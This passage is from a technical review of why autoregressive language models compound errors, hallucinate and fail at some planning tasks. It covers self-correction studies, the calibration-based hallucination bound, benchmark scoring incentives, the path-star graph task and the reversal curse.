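Here eₜ is the size of the error after step t, ε is the new error that each step adds, and s is the sensitivity. If s is below 1, each step shrinks the existing error, and the total error never exceeds ε / (1 − s). If s is above 1, the total error grows exponentially. With ε = 0.01, the error after ten steps is about 0.02 if s is 0.5, and 1.13 if s is 1.5.

Li and colleagues study the general case, in which a step can depend on all earlier ones. They proved that a simple transformer trained to fit linear functions step by step learns to shrink its errors, so longer reasoning makes its answer more accurate. But when they trained small language models to carry out procedures such as finding the shortest path through a network, the extra loss from relying on the model's own earlier steps grew quickly over six steps.

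The theory's upper limit on this loss is often very loose. It was about 8 times the measured value for one model and at least 100,000 times for two others. But the researchers used the theory to design a training method that lowers the sensitivity. The method reduced their measure of amplification by a factor of 3 to 8 and raised accuracy by 3.5% on average. The models still wrote from left to right, so the growth of errors comes partly from training.

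### Repairing mistakes

A model can limit the damage from a mistake by ignoring it, as Qwen3 did with the running totals, or by noticing and fixing it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested the second ability by presenting the same mistake in two ways. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer appeared as the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui calculated

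blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake but 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that did not reason before answering. These models were often able to correct the mistake but didn't when it appeared in their own reply.

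When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often some of the models reached the right answer after a mistake in their own reply.

| Model | No reasoning | No reasoning, with "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
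| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The Qwen3 rows are especially informative because each compares two modes of one model, with the same weights. Both modes write from left to right and neither can erase what it has written, yet Qwen3-32B recovered 4.5% of the time in one mode and 89.4% in the other.

Tsui acknowledges that comparing the user's mistakes with the model's own cannot separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of where it appears. The model responds to a mistake in the user's message in a new turn, whereas a mistake in its own reply often comes at a point where the reply seems finished. Some models may have stopped there, which adding "Wait" prevents.

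von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, planted disruptions in the middle of a model's reasoning. They took nine open reasoning models and used only problems that all of them could solve, including 600 in mathematics. They cut each chain of thought at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and inserted one of seven disruptions. Some were misleading, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others were irrelevant, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or harmless, such as a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. The model then continued eight times from the altered text.

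In most cases, the models still solved nearly all problems in at least five of eight attempts. After one invented fact about multiplying by 9, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Early disruptions did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

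In another experiment, one model continued another's disrupted reasoning. QwQ-32B, a strong model, succeeded on 97% of problems when it took over from the smallest model, while the smallest model succeeded on only 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B. Success therefore depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model had started it.

Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences questioned what came before. That share jumped after a disruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Paraphrasing was meant to be harmless, but it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other disruption, including the wrong steps.

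Recovery also takes extra text. After a wrong step, most models' reasoning was 9% to 32% longer, and a Wikipedia paragraph made reasoning at least 53% longer.

These results probably overstate how well the models handle their own mistakes. A different model wrote the wrong steps, which may make them easier to spot, and every problem was within the models' ability. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes a harder test that puts an unhelpful thought at the start of the reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues say that models struggled to recover from these misleading openings, but they regard the test as closer to an attack because it uses none of the model's own reasoning.

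### The training behind self-correction

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise recovering from its own mistakes, because an attempt that goes wrong and then recovers can receive the same reward as a flawless one. Bengio and colleagues also wanted models to practise on their own mistakes, but their method still required the next word of the original text after a mistake, whereas reinforcement learning lets the model write a correction.

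Ordinary training examples rarely contain corrections, because people prefer polished answers. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" in post-training datasets. The typical example had none in five ordinary datasets, but had 30 in one large dataset written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the two large collections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematical problems even though more than 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics. It had apparently learned a general habit of rechecking from ordinary examples, without any reinforcement learning of its own. A few thousand examples were enough to remove most of the blind spot for these fairly simple mistakes, whereas Razied, in the LessWrong debate, had expected such training to need a collection of corrections many times larger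 than the internet.

### Erasing and correcting

A left-to-right model can therefore correct a mistake without erasing it. But the mistake stays in the model's input and can lead to more mistakes unless the model has been trained to avoid them.

Developers can also add erasing to a left-to-right model. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* describes a form of reinforcement learning in which Qwen3 models write in segments. If the model's predictions within a segment are too uncertain, the system deletes it and samples a new one. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 21.5% before this training and 44.8% after. The best of four reinforcement learning methods without erasing reached 41.4%, so erasing helped, but most of the improvement was possible without it.

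A model has to detect a mistake before it can erase or correct it. Uncertainty is an imperfect signal of a mistake, since a model can be confident and wrong. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Being able to delete text would not have helped with the rest unless the models were also better at finding their errors.

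## Would a model that does not write left to right still state falsehoods?

A model can state a falsehood without having made an earlier mistake. When it gives the wrong birthday for an obscure person, the date may be the first thing it writes. If the training text never mentioned that birthday, writing the day and month in a different order would not help. For cases like this, Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a model fitted to text states falsehoods, and the limit doesn't depend on the order in which the model writes.

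### Judging and generating

The proof compares writing a text with judging whether a finished text is valid. It starts with a set of plausible texts, some valid and some false, such as statements of people's birthdays. The "Is-It-Valid" problem is to label texts from this set as valid or false. Half of the texts to be labeled are valid and appear in proportion to their frequency in real writing. The other half are false, with every false text equally likely to appear.

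Any language model can take this exam, because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues count a text as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts, and as rejected otherwise. They then prove that a model that does badly on the exam must also generate falsehoods:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is false.
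- err_iiv is the share of the exam that the model gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false texts. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, so |V|/|E| is small.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between two shares, that of the model's own output and that of real text, to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|.

Suppose the texts are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model rejects every date because 1/365 is below it. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the exam, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

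The proof adds up the false output on the two sides of the threshold:

1. Above the threshold, the exam mistakes are false texts that the model accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The false output here is therefore at least twice the exam mistakes.
2. Below the threshold, the exam mistakes are valid texts that the model rejects. Valid texts fill only half of the exam, so twice these mistakes equals the share of real text below the threshold.
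3. The share of the model's own output below the threshold is at least that share minus δ.
4. Little of this output can be valid. There are only |V| valid texts, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E| here, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest is false.
5. Adding the false output from both sides gives the bound.

### Why calibration matters

The bound is weak when δ is large. For example, if real text always gives a date, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors and has a δ of 1. But a large δ doesn't make a model truthful, since a model that always gives the same wrong date also has a δ of 1.

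Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose 60% of a model's output is above the threshold but only 50% of real text is. The model would then fit its training text better if the probability of every text above the threshold were lowered and the rest raised to compensate. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the standard training loss under this adjustment, so δ is zero at a minimum of the loss. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 agree with this in one respect. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

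The theorem covers diffusion models because it holds for any probability distribution over texts. The argument that δ is small applies less directly to them. Masked diffusion models usually train on an upper bound on the standard loss rather than the loss itself, and filling several positions at once can change the probabilities further. Kalai and colleagues did not measure δ for a diffusion model.

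### Facts that appear once

To turn the bound into a number, we need to estimate how often a model will lack the relevant fact. Alan Turing found that the chance that the next item drawn from a source is new is roughly the share of items drawn so far that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would give birthdays that are not in the training set. A calibrated base model asked about people in the same proportions would guess these missing birthdays and almost always be wrong, so it should err on at least about 20% of birthdays.

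The exact theorem subtracts several terms. With N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

|E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, 364 for a birthday. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that errs at only about the rate s. It memorises every fact it has seen and, for the rest, picks among the possible answers with equal probability. It also outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training text. Adding such admissions to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns how often people admit ignorance rather than learning to admit it whenever it lacks a fact.

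Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the result in 2023, which did not include prompts or the option to say "I don't know". Their example was a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. If half of such sentences appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. A fact can appear only once even in a collection the size of the web, because developers deliberately remove duplicates and many details in obituaries or the notes of public meetings appear nowhere else.

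Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They used 10,000 statements about films to train very simple models that choose each word based only on the previous one. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too.

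They also made models miscalibrated on purpose, by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups, which included transformers fine-tuned on short biographies. The experiments support the link between rare facts, calibration and false output, but the size of the effect varied a lot between models. None of the models was a diffusion model, so the claim that the floor applies to diffusion models rests on the proof.

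### What the generation method can add

Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their analysis "does not rely on properties of next-word prediction" or of transformers. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), instead attributes the first stage of the problem to "next-word pretraining". The theorem is the same, and the new wording excludes no model, because the paper defines next-word prediction as the chain-rule factorisation, which exists for every distribution over texts. The change is therefore not a concession to critics of left-to-right generation.

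The theorem sets a lower limit on the errors of any calibrated model, whether it writes left to right or by diffusion. A model cannot learn a birthday that is missing from its training text, whatever order it writes in. But the authors accept that a particular architecture can cause additional errors.

One of their examples is a trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" using only the words "out of". It will be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences, however much text it trains on. A model that uses the whole sentence avoids this problem.

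In a more recent case, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same developer, spells the word out and counts correctly. Both models write from left to right, so something about DeepSeek-V3 other than its writing direction caused the error.

Invented references are harder to explain, because books and articles usually appear many times online, on authors' web pages, in indexes and in other works, so few of them should be facts seen once. Yet false references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such details less reliably than a database would. Kalai and Vempala had earlier said that other architectures might help with facts that appear often. A diffusion model could therefore do better on references without contradicting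 the theorem, but only a matched comparison would show whether it does.

### Can a model escape the floor?

The theorem does not apply to uncalibrated models. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define "innovation" as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated.

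Without an extra assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows, so enough data might still have eliminated hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound depends instead on how often the model innovates, and doesn't weaken in this way. They treat a language model as any procedure that turns a set of texts into probabilities for statements, so their result also covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

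The result depends on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers but not for arithmetic. A model may never have read that 572 is less than 120,523, but it can work this out from a general rule. The theorem therefore applies only where the training text gives no clue about which new statements are true, and it doesn't show that a model can only repeat its training text or hallucinate.

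A model can also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so they reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models and restrict it to calibrated base models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues instead that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination. But if abstaining counts as a valid response, a model with a fixed list of safe answers is a counterexample to the claim that every possible model must hallucinate. The practical question is how many useful answers a model has to give up to avoid stating falsehoods.

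### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, and the second half of their account tries to explain why it has not. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 10% sure of an answer, guessing earns an average of 0.1 points and abstaining earns none. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

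Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an unhelpful answer can get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

They also compared two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows the results with the question alone and with an added instruction to guess if unsure.

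| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy without the instruction came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

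Kalai and colleagues propose using "open rubrics", which means telling the model how mistakes will be scored. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t), then answering scores more on average than "I don't know" only when the model is more than t confident. For t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance scores −0.2.

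One experiment tested whether stating a penalty for mistakes in the prompt would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt stated the scoring rule and a mistake lost as many points as a correct answer earned, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro.

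Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough, though. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Users also rarely say how confident they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues admit, so a model still has to estimate how serious a mistake would be.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) qualifies the argument about guessing. On a multiple-choice test, even a random guess has a chance of being right, so guessing is always better than abstaining. When a model has to write its own answer, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the right answer. The paper also finds an incentive to guess in training. A common form of reinforcement learning on the GSM8K mathematics problems gives no reward to an answer without the correct number, so "I don't know" scores the same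 as a wrong answer.

It is harder to show that benchmarks are the main reason hallucination persists. The scoring argument is sound, but no one has repeated the development of a leading model with different benchmarks. Developers can evidently resist, to some extent, the incentive to build models that guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it often abstains, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models.

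### Training models to abstain

Changing the reward during training is a more direct test, because the network and its order of writing stay the same. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes such a test on Qwen3-8B, an open autoregressive model. A correct answer or an admission of uncertainty earned one point, and a wrong answer earned none.

The original model rarely abstained. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual benchmark, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters of all questions to about 27%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model abstained 27.5% of the time, and accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. The model mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, but it also abstained on some it would have got right, so overall accuracy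 fell, by less than 15% in relative terms.

Under this scoring rule, a model could get full marks by never answering, so the size of the reward for abstaining matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different sizes on several models and datasets, and found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

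In these results, training alone removed most of one model's wrong answers on PopQA, which counts against LeCun's claim that autoregressive models can't be made more factual without a major redesign. The results did not show that the model had learned any new facts. A diffusion model trained on the same text would also have to abstain on facts it had never seen, and ordinary grading would reward it for guessing in the same way.

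### Errors the theory does not explain

The theorem assumes the training text contains no errors, but real training text contains many, and a model can repeat a popular misconception whatever order it writes in. The floor may therefore be higher in practice than the formula gives.

The account based on facts seen once explains little about errors of reasoning. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes on arithmetic or other matters that follow from rules. They also see no such reason for a summary to contradict its source document, since a program that could detect the contradiction could discard the summary. Unusual questions, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead, can also mislead a model. Some problems, such as decrypting a message without the key or factoring large numbers, are hard because of the amount of computation they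 require.

The theory also has little bearing on abusive text, repetition loops or ignored instructions. In the proof, "false" can stand for any kind of unwanted text, but only if the training text contains none of it. The web contains plenty of abuse, so a model can produce it just by fitting the web well.

Finally, the theorem treats a response with one falsehood and a response with ten as equally wrong. A biography with one invented date counts the same as one in which snowballing has led the model to also invent a career that fits the date. Left-to-right generation could therefore make long answers much worse without changing the error rate the theorem describes.

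## What does next-token training fail to teach?

A model can fail to learn something even when its training text contains it. Bachmann and Nagarajan trace one such failure to teacher forcing. Unlike exposure bias, this failure arises during training, before the model reads any of its own output.

### A puzzle with one hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan's test uses a path-star graph, in which several separate arms of numbered points, or nodes, lead out from one starting node. The model receives the starting node, a goal at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the links between nodes. It has to write the path from the start to the goal.

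Suppose the start is node 5, with three arms:

- 5 → 12 → 3 → 8
- 5 → 7 → 20 → 14
- 5 → 9 → 1 → 16

If the goal is 14, the answer is 5, 7, 20, 14. The easiest way to find it is to work backwards, because only 20 leads to 14 and only 7 leads to 20. A left-to-right model has to do this before it writes 7.

Under teacher forcing, the model receives the true path so far at every step. To predict 20, it gets "5, 7" and only has to find the link that starts at 7. To predict 14, it finds the link that starts at 20. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut fails only at the first step, because three links start at node 5.

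A model that has learned only the shortcut gives 12, 7 and 9 a probability of 1/3 each. It picks an arm at random and then follows it perfectly, so it may write "5, 12, 3, 8", which is a valid path but ends at the wrong node. The chance that the whole answer is correct is 1/3 × 1 × 1 = 1/3, or 1/d for a graph with d arms.

More training on the first step helps little. To predict 7, the model has to chain several look-ups, and one wrong look-up makes the prediction no better than a guess. Training therefore reinforces a nearly right method no more than an entirely wrong one. If each look-up has ten candidate operations, a method with four look-ups is one of 10,000 combinations. The model could have learned the look-ups one at a time from the later nodes, but it has already learned to predict those nodes with the shortcut.

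### Removing the shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer from 2019, wrote the whole path correctly.

| Arms | Nodes on the path | Random choice of arm | Teacher forcing | No true prefixes | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
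| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Replacing the earlier nodes of the answer with a meaningless symbol removed the true prefixes from training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. On the five-arm graph, the model learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it worked back from the goal. But this training was often too hard: a small transformer trained from scratch solved only the smallest graph, and Mamba solved none.

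In the reversed version, the model wrote the path from the goal to the start, so each step had only one possible answer. Training still used teacher forcing, and the model still wrote one token at a time. A left-to-right model can therefore learn this task if the training text presents the steps in a convenient order.

Two further tests support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave models a random first step, the models followed the resulting arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time on graphs with up to ten arms. When they gave the correct first step, accuracy barely fell even on 40-node paths. The models therefore fail at the first step, whereas errors build up gradually in LeCun's formula.

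### What else makes the puzzle hard?

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) used small models and graphs with two to five arms to look for causes other than teacher forcing. Ordinary left-to-right transformers failed in all 11 training runs at every size. But they succeeded in every run when the links of each arm stayed together in order and the question came before the graph. This version is much easier because a model can find the first step by counting back a fixed distance from the goal.

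With shuffled links, the most successful model was a transformer with two-way attention that learned by filling in masked positions. It succeeded in every run with two, three or five arms and in 91% of runs with four. It needed more layers than the first models, and training examples that repeated the same graph with different goals. This repetition made accidental patterns in the data harder to fit. Frydenlund also proved that a transformer with causal attention can represent a solution, so the difficulty is in learning one.

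In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got ordinary left-to-right transformers to learn the task through several small changes to their training. These included hiding or replacing some of the true earlier nodes, choosing the goal from anywhere along an arm, and mixing graphs with arms of different lengths.

Frydenlund thinks the changes work because each gives the model smaller versions of the problem to learn from. In the example above, a goal of 20 takes one fewer look-up than a goal of 14. Some of the changes leave the shortcut available, so a model can learn the task without having the shortcut removed. All of the changes became less reliable on larger graphs.

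Frydenlund also questions whether the puzzle tests planning. In one experiment, the model first had to list each arm's first node with its last, which involves no choice between arms. It learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. The hard part seems to be rebuilding an arm from shuffled links between meaningless numbers, a situation that rarely arises in ordinary writing.

More data helps too. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained left-to-right transformers on up to 50 million different graphs to predict each graph's description as well as the path. Accuracy exceeded 95% in most settings. Models trained to predict only the path failed even with the same number of graphs.

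### Changing the text or the targets

Another remedy is to put part of the plan into the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Trelawney, which copies a later piece of the path to just before the first step and marks it with special symbols. In the example, a model might learn from the text "5, (later: 20), 7, 20, 14". The method also trains the model on ordinary examples and leaves its network unchanged.

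On five-node paths, this raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with two arms and from 5% to 100% with 20 arms, even when the model wrote the path directly. On ten-node paths with two arms, accuracy stayed at 50% when the model wrote the path directly, but the best version reached 91% when it wrote a later piece of the path first.

Training a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once can also help. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy on a two-arm graph, no matter how much training data they had. Models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with 500,000 examples. All the models wrote one token at a time when tested.

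Huang and colleagues then used a branching tree, in which every step requires a choice and the shortcut doesn't work. Next-token training now improved with more data, but training to predict extra tokens still did better in most settings. This is probably because the extra target teaches the first layer to attend to the goal, so the next layer can trace backwards from it. They proved this for a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest star graph.

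The benefit varies a lot between tasks. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle of assigning true or false to each variable so that every condition holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven-token training. On Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Predicting extra tokens doesn't always solve the star graph either. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that two multi-token methods failed on a graph with five arms and five-node paths, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved it with perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict its own next internal state reached close to 100% accuracy on every graph tested.

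All these successful models can write from left to right, so the original failure comes from training, including the amount and order of the data. This supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's criticism of next-token training as a way to learn such tasks, but also shows that the failure isn't permanent.

### Diffusion models on the same puzzle

Trainin and colleagues also trained diffusion models on star graphs, with the same basic network they used for their autoregressive models. Both kinds could reach near-perfect accuracy, but the autoregressive models needed more examples, and this gap widened as the graphs grew. Larger networks narrowed the gap but did not close it.

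The diffusion models needed fewer examples because they filled in the path from the goal back to the start, without being instructed to. This order let them find one link at a time, whereas the autoregressive models first learned single links and then had to learn to chain them. The two kinds of model needed about as many examples as each other when both had to write the path in reverse, and also when both had to predict only the first step.

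Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models found an efficient way to avoid looking ahead and did not become better at it. The method also depended on filling in few nodes at a time. On a two-arm graph with 20-node paths, average accuracy per node was above 99% when the model filled one or two nodes per step, but 76% with four and 36% with eight. When the researchers split a path into two blocks and had the model fill one after the other, it wrote the first block from left to right because the end of the path was not yet available.

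A model that can generate tokens in any order won't necessarily learn to use the easy order. In Frydenlund's 2024 experiments, masked models could in principle write the path backwards, but they did not learn to.

### Planning in larger models

Newer and larger models can look further ahead without writing anything down, but not by much. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models for only the first step on a star graph and counted a path length as within reach if the model did clearly better than chance. They trained each model on a single path length, so it couldn't build up from easier cases. A small transformer could look three steps ahead, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could look five steps ahead. GPT-5.4 reached seven with its reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt.

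Discovering a method was harder than applying it. Models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models trained on five-step problems solved some eight-step problems. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search before answering, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Writing out the reasoning has much the same effect as reversing the path, because it lets a left-to-right model take the easy steps first.

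Models may not plan far ahead within their written reasoning either. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes an attempt to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal state. The correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, but not for later ones. Longer foresight appeared only on tasks with a regular structure, such as working out whether a count is odd or even.

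It is unclear how much this matters for creative writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a story in which Bob betrays his friend Alex and is later revealed as a double agent. The writer has to decide on the twist before writing the betrayal. But a model trained by teacher forcing can predict the twist from the events before it, so it may never learn that the twist determined those events. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect such a model to write arbitrary conflicts and then improvise explanations for them. This conjecture is untested, and Frydenlund considers it unfounded, or at least very limited, because small changes to the star-graph task remove the failure. A writer's outline would also put the twist before the betrayal.

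### The reversal curse

The order in which training text states a fact also affects whether a model can retrieve it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that an autoregressive model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about people they had invented, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Some facts always had the name first, some always had the description first, and others appeared in both orders to show the model that such facts are reversible. The researchers tested the model only on the first two groups, each with 30 facts and 30 paraphrases of each fact.

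| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name when prompted with the description. Larger models, more paraphrases and a larger dataset made no difference.

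Berglund and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real people. In questions based on 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This test is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text, and GPT-4 may have learned in post-training to avoid questions about private individuals. But base versions of Llama-1, which had no such post-training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

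The reversal curse affects facts stored in the model's weights. If the prompt states that A is B, a model can easily work out that B is A. Next-token training on "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" raises the probability of the title after the name, but it doesn't directly train the model to predict the name after the title.

A simple remedy is to train on text in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reversed the order of words in training text while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Models trained on both the original and reversed text did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

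### Does two-way attention lift the curse?

The reversal curse affects masked models less. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found that BERT, an early model with two-way attention, was immune to it. LLaDA's developers tested their diffusion model on completing poems both forwards and backwards, and also reported an advantage on reversal.

Two differences could explain this. Masked models can use text on both sides of a gap, and their training includes predicting A when B is visible. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, separated the two by giving left-to-right models a similar exercise. Each training example contained a fact with a gap, followed by the complete fact:

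"___ composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*."

The model learned to predict only the second sentence, so it had to produce the name after reading the title. It still used causal attention and predicted one token at a time. The table shows how often models answered reversed questions correctly. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0% on all three tests.

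| Test | Masked model, two-way attention | Left-to-right model with gaps | Either model, if A was never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Two-way attention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reversing a fact. Both models needed practice at predicting A from B. The masked models scored higher on the last two tests, but this doesn't show that two-way attention helped, because the researchers compared BERT with Gemma 3, a newer and much larger model with different pretraining.

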